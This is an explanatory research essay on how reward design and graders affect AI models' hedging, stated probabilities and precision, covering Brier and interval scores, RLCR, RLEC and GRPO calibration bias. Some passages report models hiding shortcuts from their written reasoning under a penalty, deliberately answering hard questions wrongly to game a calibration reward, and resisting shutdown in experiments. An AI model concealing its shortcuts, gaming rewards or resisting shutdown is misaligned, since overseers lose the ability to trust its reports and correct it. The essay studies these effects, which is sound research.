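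The evaluation also used the same Gemini model as training, so a mistake that Gemini tends to miss could earn a good reward and then go unnoticed in the results. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the same captions, its hallucination counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for the captioner before reinforcement learning and at 0.45 afterwards. The paper's explanation is that the remaining errors are subtler. That would fit the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that training leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, although the change reflects the whole training run and not the ambiguity penalty in particular.

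A penalty on wording can also remove the words without removing what they described. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google could detect this because it measured the shortcuts separately from the words. The captioning experiment has no separate measure of doubt, so the captioner may have become more certain of what it saw, or it may only have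 stopped writing "possibly".

### What a research grader would lack

Even with the image in view, the judge relied heavily on the human-written references. When the developers reran the evaluation on the same captions without them, and with somewhat different instructions, Gemini found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. It missed about a third of the false claims it had found before. Someone grading the conclusion of a new study has no reference conclusion, and instead of an image has a set of experiments whose meaning may be in dispute.

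The rule that hedging is an error only where the image is clear seems right for research too, with "evidence" in place of "image", but it is harder to apply. People will mostly agree on whether a photograph shows the colour of an awning. Researchers disagree about whether the shutdown experiments show self-preservation, and a grader who thinks the answer is obvious will mark "either explanation may be right" as an evasion. Graders who follow the rule will accept an honest "undecided" only if they can recognise that a question is open even when they favour one answer.

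Counting phrases requires no such judgment, so a developer could apply the penalty to research right away. Of the four write-ups of the shutdown experiments, only the undecided one would be penalized. It contains one listed phrase ("may be") and is too short to be allowed a hedge without penalty, so it would lose about 10% of its reward. Replacing 37.5% with "perhaps a third" would reduce the reward by the same amount.

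In captioning, the score depends on a claim-by-claim check as well as the phrase count, and that check can take far more than 10% from a caption that is confidently wrong. If a research grader can't make that check, the phrase count would matter much more to the ranking. The penalty would also affect short texts more. One free hedge per 90 words would allow a hundred in a 9,000-word paper, so the penalty would barely affect the full paper, but a 200-word abstract would get only two. The pressure to drop hedges would therefore be strongest in the abstract, which is the part most people read.

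## Rewards for stating a probability

The penalty on the image captioner depended on how many hedges it used, not on whether they were justified. A developer can avoid this by having a model state a probability and scoring it against the truth. The captioner would then replace "possibly red" with "60% likely to be red", which scores higher than "95% likely" if the awning is orange and lower if it is red.

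The Brier score, a standard way to do this, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Let q be the stated probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. As a reward, the score becomes

R = 1 − (q − y)².

If the model believes the claim has probability p, its expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when the model states what it believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

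| | Expected reward for saying 0.5 | Expected reward for saying 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Believes 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A model that puts the probability at 0.9 but reports 0.5 to be safe lowers its expected score by 0.16 points, and so does a model that puts it at 0.5 but reports 0.9. The grader needs no separate penalty for ambiguity, because evasion already lowers the score as much as an equally large overclaim.

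A model earns less on average for an honest 0.5 than for an honest 0.9 because the question is more uncertain, and it can't remove the difference by overstating its confidence. The difference may look like a penalty for ambiguity, but it would only matter if the model could choose its questions, since it would then do better by choosing easy ones.

The Brier score barely penalizes small misstatements. A model that believes a claim is 90% likely loses only 0.01 on average by claiming certainty. A model that believes 40% and writes 37.5% loses about 0.0006, so the score does almost nothing to discourage spurious decimals. (Ranges need a different scoring rule.) Even a slight preference elsewhere in training for answers that sound sure or exact can outweigh losses of this size.

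### Penalizing the middle of the scale

Suppose a grader still deducts b points for any probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 then has an expected score of 0.75 − b if it reports 0.5. Reporting 0.6 avoids the deduction but lowers the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01, to 0.74. If b is more than 0.01, the honest answer has the lower expected score.

Any penalty above 0.01 moves every report out of the band, because the other beliefs inside it are closer to an edge and misstating them lowers the score even less. Reports that would honestly be about 50% then bunch at 0.4 and 0.6, which a developer can test for. A smaller penalty changes the reports only for beliefs within √b of an edge. With b = 0.0025, for example, a model that believes 0.56 would report 0.6, but one that believes 0.52 would still report 0.52.

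A very large penalty does no more harm than one just above 0.01. Once the model reports 0.6, going on to 0.9 would lower its expected score by another 0.15 without avoiding any further penalty. The earlier model of verdicts had no such limit, because a larger ambiguity penalty kept lowering the bar for a verdict. Asking for probabilities therefore limits the harm, at least when the band is narrow. If the grader penalized everything between 0.1 and 0.9, a penalty above 0.16 would make a model with no idea of the answer report 90% confidence.

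Even the narrow band could matter in research. At a probability of exactly 0.5, both edges score the same, so the choice between them may depend on something irrelevant, such as which explanation the grader seems to favour. "Either explanation may be right" then becomes "self-preservation is the likelier explanation", and readers may well remember the direction but forget that the probability was only 60%.

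A general bonus for confident numbers distorts more answers than a band does. If the bonus rises linearly from 0 at a stated probability of 0.5 to 0.1 points at 0 or 1, the best response is to state every probability 0.1 further from 0.5 than one believes, up to the limits of 0 and 1. A belief of 0.7 is reported as 0.8, and a belief of 0.9 is reported as 1.

### Training for correctness and calibration together

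Damani and colleagues built the Brier score into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer, and states its confidence q. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns the most at full confidence, and a wrong one loses the most.

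The first y is needed because the model chooses the answer as well as the probability. With the Brier part alone, it could give an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the full reward, a model that gives an answer with probability p of being correct, and states p as its confidence, earns p² points on average, so it scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

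In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. A second set of runs used 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

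Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
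| Maths | Three maths sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. The ordinary reward made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than before training, when the error was 0.40 for the six sets and 0.45 for the five. Two other models trained on HotpotQA showed the same pattern, although the calibration error of one of them, Qwen3-8B, fell only from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA.

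However, a model can be evasive and still have a low calibration error. A model that is right 62% of the time and always says "62%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model, which nearly always claimed to be almost certain, and 0.21 for RLCR. Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA could therefore have come from learning the right average. RLCR did learn more than that, since its confidence varied widely and tended to be higher for correct answers. But its ability to tell good answers from bad improved much less than the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests.

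The comparison also favours RLCR because the ordinary model was not trained to state its confidence and had to add a number when asked. A second model, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. It did slightly worse than RLCR on the six unfamiliar sets (0.24 against 0.21), and this approach needed two large models instead of one.

The reward improved calibration more than instructions to think about doubt did. Having the ordinary model analyse its uncertainty before stating a number only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09. Adding "consider what might be wrong" to a prompt is therefore probably not enough to produce calibrated conclusions.

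### Rewards that lean one way

Many scoring rules are proper, and they don't all penalize overclaiming and underclaiming equally. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) orders several reward functions from most lenient to harshest on overconfidence. Honesty is still the best choice under all but one of them, though they differ in how much they penalize a stated confidence that is slightly off. The exception is the plain correctness reward, which ignores stated confidence.

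Each of these rewards has a maximum of 1, given for a correct answer stated with full confidence. The losses in reward below follow from the rewards' formulas, for a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right.

| Reward | Average cost of claiming 0.7 | Average cost of claiming 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
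| Brier (as in RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this range. The models became less overconfident as the rewards penalized overclaiming more heavily, except for one model on one maths set, where badly formatted answers affected the results. The models were most overconfident when rewarded only for correctness, and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000. The Brier and hybrid rewards produced good calibration in the maths runs that the paper plots in detail.

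Overconfidence-1000 has much weaker incentives overall than the Brier reward. Its penalty for overclaiming by 0.2 is about a seventh as large, so the model may have stayed overconfident because it had little reason to change, rather than because it learned which side the reward favours. A fairer test would scale the rewards so that they differ only in which side they favour.

Penalizing overclaiming heavily may also make answers less accurate. On the easier questions of DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the smallest Qwen model was right 53% of the time after ordinary training and 33% after training with the hybrid reward. In theory, the hybrid reward gives the model no reason to answer worse. The other rewards in the table led to accuracy much closer to that of ordinary training, so the drop may reflect unstable training.

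Tan and colleagues also found that too much weight on calibration can teach a model to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. When they doubled the Brier part of the RLCR reward, the average reward for an honest answer became p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. On the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this happened most on the hardest questions.

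| Difficulty | Correctness only | RLCR reward | RLCR reward with Brier part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

On DeepMath, the doubled version drove accuracy almost to zero, but on an easier maths set it barely lowered it. Some of the deliberately wrong answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who tries to reduce overclaiming by raising the calibration penalty could end up with a model that avoids hard questions yet looks well calibrated.

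The same problem limits the logarithmic score, which would otherwise be an attractive remedy for false certainty. It scores a stated confidence q as ln(q) if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1. Even with an added point for correctness, a model scores better by giving up whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy guessing task, where accuracy fell to zero, but not on HotpotQA, where a log version of RLCR reached 59.5%. Keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1 reduces the risk.

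### How a training algorithm can undo the rule

Under a proper scoring rule, a model earns the highest average reward by stating the probability it believes, but the training algorithm may not maximize average reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when they predict chance events.

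Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.7, and the model generates a group of two answers, one giving the probability as 0.7 and the other as 0.9.

| Outcome | Probability | Brier reward for 0.7 | Brier reward for 0.9 | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.9, by 0.08 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.7, by 0.32 |

The honest answer scores higher on average, by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. The overclaimed answer, 0.9, wins 70% of the time, but by a smaller margin than when it loses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win the same size, so only the number of wins counts and 0.9 is favoured. A group of 0.9 and 0.99 would favour 0.99 in the same way. For any claim more likely true than false, the stated probability keeps rising until the model claims near certainty.

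Larger groups preserve some information about the sizes, but the bias has the same direction. When the model's predictions are above 0.5, its rewards vary more if the claim turns out false than if it turns out true. The division therefore shrinks the updates from surprising outcomes the most, and this effect strengthens as the model grows more confident.

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes". With GRPO and a logarithmic score, the model learned to output 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.24. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards reduced the error to 0.002, and two other common algorithms also produced good calibration.

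They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene experiments, in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and measured the effect on the cell. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%) because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would not have noticed the overconfidence.

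This is the closest of these experiments to scientific research. Its result was good, but the researchers balanced the data so that half the genes had a strong effect, and strong effects are rare in the full experiment. A model that learned calibration on the balanced set would probably overstate the chance of an effect in a real screen.

Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, so their results don't show what standard GRPO would do with the same rewards. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic score, but their calculations suggest the same bias for the Brier score.

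Dividing by the standard deviation could also magnify an ambiguity penalty. If the answers in a group score equally except that half lose 0.02 for being ambiguous, then after the division the penalty discourages those answers as strongly as a one-point deduction would. A developer who intends 0.02 as a small penalty may therefore train the model strongly against answering "undecided".

### Stating the cost of an error in the question

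Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses. To prevent this, Kalai and colleagues would state their scoring rule, including the deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake, in the question itself. In results they cite from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors. A hidden penalty for errors would change the ranking, but people disagree about how large it should be, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess in an exam and decline to answer where errors matter. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports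 that the newer model became the more accurate of the two once the questions stated how the scoring worked.

Training a model to use such a statement was difficult. In an earlier method, the prompt named a confidence target t, and the training rewards followed the same rule. The model should have abstained more often at higher targets, but it behaved almost identically at all of them. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure largely to the same division in GRPO. If half the answers in a group abstain and the other half are wrong, the division gives the same result whether a mistake loses 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model almost never received a signal that distinguished the targets.

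He and colleagues removed the division. The penalties then took effect, but at high targets they were large enough to disrupt training. A mistake loses 9 points at a target of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. The researchers therefore multiplied all the rewards for a target by the same factor, which shrinks the penalties at high targets without changing when it is worth answering. The factor starts at 1 and falls to 1 − t during training. At the end, a correct answer at a target of 0.9 earns 0.1 points and a mistake loses 0.9, still nine times as much.

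With the resulting method, called RLEC, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained more often as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, going from about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. On competition maths, though, raising a low target removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones.

Obscure facts were much harder. On a checked version of SimpleQA, even a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. Stating the penalty for an error only helps if the model can roughly predict when it is likely to be wrong.

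Confidence targets and stated probabilities are closely related. Saying "70%" amounts to agreeing to answer at every target below 0.7 and abstain at every target above it. He et al. prove that the end-of-training RLEC rewards, added up over all targets, equal half the RLCR reward. In practice the two methods performed similarly. At the smaller size, RLEC met its targets more reliably but RLCR earned a higher overall score. At the larger size, RLEC was ahead on both. The RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so rewarding a number didn't encourage needless decimals, at least here.

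In research, a confidence target would let a reader decide how sure a model must be before it gives a verdict. An ambiguity penalty would lower that threshold without changing the stated target. Suppose the prompt sets the target at 0.9 and the grader deducts 9 points for a mistake, but also 1 point for "undecided". The model would then get a better expected score by answering whenever its confidence is above 0.8, even though the stated rule tells it not to answer below 0.9.

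### The need for an outcome

All of these rewards need an outcome to score against. HotpotQA and the maths problems come with answers, and biologists had finished the gene experiments before anyone trained a model to predict their outcomes. There is no known answer to whether self-preservation explains the shutdown results.

Some research questions never resolve, but a grader can sometimes get an outcome to score against by asking for a prediction. For example, a model might give a probability that Grok 4 will resist shutdown in more than 10% of runs when no instruction competes with the shutdown request. Someone can then run that test and grade the probability with the Brier score. But the score covers only the prediction, and both explanations might allow the same result.

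The grader also has to fix the claim in advance. In RLCR, the question determines what counts as a correct answer, so a vague reply to a maths problem is wrong. But a model writing a research conclusion usually chooses what to claim. Under the same reward, "shutdown behaviour deserves serious attention", stated at 99%, would score better than an informative claim with a 70% chance of being true. A proper scoring rule encourages the model to state honest probabilities, but it doesn't reward the model for making informative claims.

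It isn't clear how much confidence a model should state in an undecided conclusion. Tan and colleagues ask whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or give its best guess with close to 0% confidence, and they leave the question to future work. Under the first option, "the evidence doesn't decide" is a claim that can be right or wrong. That suits research better, but someone then has to judge whether the claim is right.

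If that judgment comes from a grader, the model learns to predict the grader's decisions. Suppose a model thinks self-preservation has a 30% chance of being the explanation, but expects the grader to accept that verdict 80% of the time. Its best answer is 80% if the grader's decision counts as the outcome. The training data would then show excellent calibration, because the grader would agree 80% of the time.

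## Numbers and details more exact than the evidence

Research conclusions often include quantities, sometimes stated as ranges, which the Brier score can't grade. A model predicting how often Grok 4 will resist shutdown in a new test could write "23%", "15% to 35%" or "a minority of runs". Each answer is more likely to be right than the one before it but tells the reader less. A grader who penalizes ambiguity pushes the model towards "23%", even when the evidence supports only a range.

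### Readers often prefer a narrow range that is wrong

Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides, later learns the true figure, and must say which aide they would rather consult in future. In one case the aides estimated what the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A said $20 to 40 billion, aide B said $18 to 20 billion, and the true figure was $22.5 billion. Cevolani and Coraci, who reanalyse several of these trials in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, report that about 80% of respondents preferred B's narrower range, although it did not contain the true figure.

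In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates in three studies of this kind. The table shows four of the pairs, with the distance from each range's midpoint to the truth in brackets.

| True value | Narrow, wrong range | Wide, right range | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 (education spending, $ billion) | 18–20 (3.5) | 20–40 (7.5) | Narrow, by about 80% |
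| 159 (members of the United Nations) | 140–150 (14) | 50–300 (16) | Narrow, by 90% |
| 1894 | 1870–1890 (14) | 1875–1925 (6) | Wide |
| 713 | 800–850 (112) | 600–800 (13) | Wide |

Yaniv and Foster explain the rankings with a model that adds up two considerations, the error as a multiple of the range's width and the width itself. The estimate of 140–150 UN members was off by 1.4 widths and the estimate of 50–300 by only 0.06. The wide range was therefore much more accurate relative to its width, but it ranked lower because it gave so little information.

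There is also a simpler explanation: people may have judged the central guess and ignored the width, since in all four pairs they preferred the range whose midpoint was closer to the truth. Under either explanation, people give a range little credit just for containing the truth, so a writer should expect little benefit from widening one to be safe.

Cevolani and Coraci argue that the preference is reasonable. They score a range by the average distance between its points and the truth, which favors the same answers people did in the three pairs they test. That seems a fair account of what makes a good guess, but using it as a training reward would encourage false precision. The average over a range can never be better than the range's best single point, so a model would always do at least as well by giving one number. In their simulation of a value between 1 and 100, with no evidence about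 where it lies, the single number 51 scores 0.75, while the honest "1 to 100" scores 0.67.

The respondents in these studies knew the right answer, but a grader of research usually doesn't and can see only how exact the conclusion is. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that readers reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it but can reward an accurate one only after the truth is known. For many research questions, the truth may never be known.

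### People's own ranges are too narrow

If readers prefer narrow ranges, writers will probably learn to supply them. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked three groups of about 44 people 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose from scales that ran from coarse to fine, answering as they would a friend. The second gave ranges they were 95% confident contained the truth. The third gave a best guess and the plus-or-minus error they expected. The ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively.

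Asking for 95% confidence didn't produce significantly wider ranges than the other two methods. To be right 95% of the time, the typical person in that group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population would become minus 280 million to 740 million, which is useless to a reader. Yaniv and Foster's explanation is roughly that people give up accuracy to say something useful.

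Each person tended to be further from the truth on the questions where they gave wider ranges, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the 95% group. The width of a range was therefore a fairly good guide to the likely error, even though the "95%" could not be taken literally.

The studies can't show that people gave narrow ranges because they wanted to be informative, since the studies varied how the question was asked but not the reward for a good answer. People may just not know how wrong they can be. Business managers estimating quantities in their own industries did about as badly. Their ranges were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time but did so only 38% to 58% of the time.

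Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe how incentives could affect how exact an answer is. A witness asked when an accident happened might consider an answer to the nearest minute, then to the nearest five minutes, then to the quarter hour, and stop at the first one the witness feels at least 90% sure of. Rewarding detail lowers that threshold, and punishing errors raises it. In their experiments, people chose how exact to be by weighing accuracy against informativeness.

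That procedure fails when the witness knows very little, because any answer they can be confident in is too coarse to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they could be as coarse as they liked. When "don't know" was available, it let them avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one that was useless. An ambiguity penalty on "undecided" discourages the equivalent answer among the writers who most need it.

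### Scoring a range

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, lets a grader penalize width and error together. Let l and u be the ends of the range, and α the chance of a miss that the writer allows, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% range. The score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the range),

and lower is better. For a 90% range, each unit of a miss costs as much as 20 units of width. Suppose Grok 4 turns out to resist shutdown in 45% of runs.

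| Stated 90% range | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 10 | 15 | 310 |
| 10% to 40% | 30 | 5 | 130 |
| 5% to 50% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The empty answer in the last row can't be wrong, but it scores worse than the informative range above it, so the grader doesn't need a separate penalty for evasion. The same is true of the Brier score.

Raising the upper end of the range by one small unit always adds one unit to the penalty for width, but takes 20 units off the penalty for missing if the truth lies above the range. This lowers the expected penalty until the chance that the truth lies above has fallen to 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and covers 90%. The interval score is therefore proper, in the sense used for stated probabilities.

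Suppose the grader also likes narrow ranges, and in effect counts the width w times. Raising the upper end by one unit then worsens the score by w units instead of one, so the writer should stop raising it when the chance of a miss on that side is w in 20. This is equivalent to replacing α with wα. The table applies this rule to a writer whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The last column shows the resulting range's average score with the width counted only once.

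| Weight on width | Coverage of the best "90%" range | Width in standard deviations | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.56 | 4.46 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.35 | 7.32 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 15.96 |

When a grader doubles the weight on width, the best-scoring range is an 80% range still labeled "90%". At five times the original weight it is a 50% range, and at ten times the best answer is a single number.

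Judging by the last column, a small distortion would be hard to notice. The 80% range scores only 8% worse than the honest one, so a developer watching the average score might mistake the difference for noise. The ten-point drop in coverage is a clearer signal.

A grader could apply such a weight without a formula. A rubric item such as "gives a sharp estimate" has the same effect if the rubric doesn't deduct as many points when the estimate is wrong.

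### Small models, asked for 99%

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models' ranges contain the true answer, using a benchmark called FermiEval. Its rough estimation questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and include how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Models answer with a power of ten and a range around it. The main tests used small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, Grok-4-fast in its results). When models gave a range with 99% confidence, it contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

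The results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that a preference for narrow ranges does not explain this, at least not on its own. For each level of confidence, the table gives the weight on width that would lead a writer with otherwise sound beliefs to the coverage Epstein and colleagues observed.

| Confidence requested | Ranges that contained the truth | Weight on width that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
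| 90% | 63% | 3.7 |
| 95% | 59% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 64% | 36 |

A steady preference would give about the same weight in every row. With a weight of 3.7 throughout, the 99% ranges would have contained the truth 96% of the time. Instead, coverage hardly changed when the requested confidence level changed, much as people's ranges got no wider when Yaniv and Foster asked for 95%.

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model reasons each time as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, and so never reaches the tails. Coverage would then level off at about the size of that part, whatever confidence level the prompt specifies, which is consistent with the flat results.

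They also built ranges directly from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer, instead of using the ranges it wrote. These ranges contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels. The model's own probabilities were therefore less overconfident than its written ranges. Training to sound exact could produce this gap, but so could difficulty in turning probabilities into a range. However, at the 90% level, the wider ranges built from probabilities had a worse interval score than the written ones (33.3 against 27.9).

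Conformal prediction, a statistical correction, worked better. It uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth falls outside the model's ranges, then widens new ranges enough to reach the target coverage. On the 99% ranges, it cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score from 238 to 109. The method relies on the new questions being like the old ones, which is a strong assumption for research on something nobody has measured before.

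### Frontier models do better, but still fall short

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven larger and newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply shortfall. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the truth 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

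The best frontier model's 90% ranges contained the truth about as often as one would expect if they were half as wide as they needed to be. This comparison measures the shortfall but doesn't explain it. Some ranges missed because they were in the wrong place. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges, for example, were fairly wide but contained the truth only 68% of the time. Coverage was also lower for larger values. Most models covered more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

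When the prompt left out the confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt without one is probably closer to how ranges appear in ordinary writing. Asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million with no confidence level. Such a range looks exact, but it is vague in that no single outcome can refute it, because the writer never said how often it should hold. A grader who asks for ranges should therefore ask for the confidence level too.

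In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% ranges, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%. More reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider across the models as a group, but didn't significantly increase how often they contained the truth.

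The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a survey result, which a model could reasonably interpret as the survey's sampling error. When thousands of people respond, that error is much smaller than the model's uncertainty about a figure it recalls only partly. The same confusion could easily arise in research, where a paper's confidence interval often reflects only the number of runs, but a reader may take it to cover everything that could be wrong with the experiment.

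These three studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether graders made the ranges narrow, or whether the models would have been worse without training. A direct test would train copies of one model with rewards that put different weights on the width of the ranges, then compare the copies' coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest training with their version of the interval score as the reward, which uses logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate. There is reason to expect the reward to affect the ranges, since Tan and colleagues found that the shape of a reward shifts stated probabilities up or down.

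### Specific words without a grader

Much of the unsupported detail in a research conclusion is in its wording, which interval scores can't assess. For example, a researcher might write "signed in Geneva in 1954" when the evidence supports only "signed in Geneva".

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether models fall back on a general statement when they don't know the specific one. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say as much as they can while asserting only what they know. Someone who doesn't know which town the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in can still say that he was born in Australia or, if they don't know the country either, that he was born somewhere.

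The researchers used Pythia, a family of older open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check which names occurred in it. They gave the models the start of a sentence about a real person, company or product, or about an invented one with a similar name, and measured the probability each model assigned to various endings. A specific ending could be right only if the name was real, while a general ending such as "a region in his country" could also be true of an invented name.

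The smallest models favored general endings, while the larger ones favored specific endings, even for invented names. The larger models did this even though they could distinguish real names from invented ones. In models with more than two billion parameters, a simple classifier reading the internal activations scored above 0.9 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier could predict whether the model was about to be specific, so both pieces of information were present in the models, but they didn't combine them.

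Pythia was trained only to predict text, without human raters or a reward model, so the preference for specific wording can exist before any grader is involved. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the training text, since encyclopedias and newspapers are mostly specific. If so, removing an ambiguity penalty would not be enough to stop unsupported detail, and a developer would have to train against it. The experiment doesn't show how much graders add to the preference.

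The test may also exaggerate the problem. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a model trained on human writing should assign it a low probability. A larger model may be better at detecting odd sentences without being more likely to assert false ones. This objection applies less to the models' own completions, in which two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, also mostly gave specific places for invented people. But these are old models that were not trained to answer questions, and a current assistant might behave quite differently.

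### Editing one claim at a time

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to remove unsupported detail without losing the rest of the answer. The system splits a finished draft into separate claims, writes a coarser version of each, and estimates how well the evidence supports both versions. It keeps the original if its support passes one threshold, uses the coarser version if that passes another, and otherwise drops the claim. For example, if the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not when, the system drops the year and keeps Geneva.

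The average value of an edited answer with m claims is

U = (1/m) × Σ [w y − e(1 − y)],

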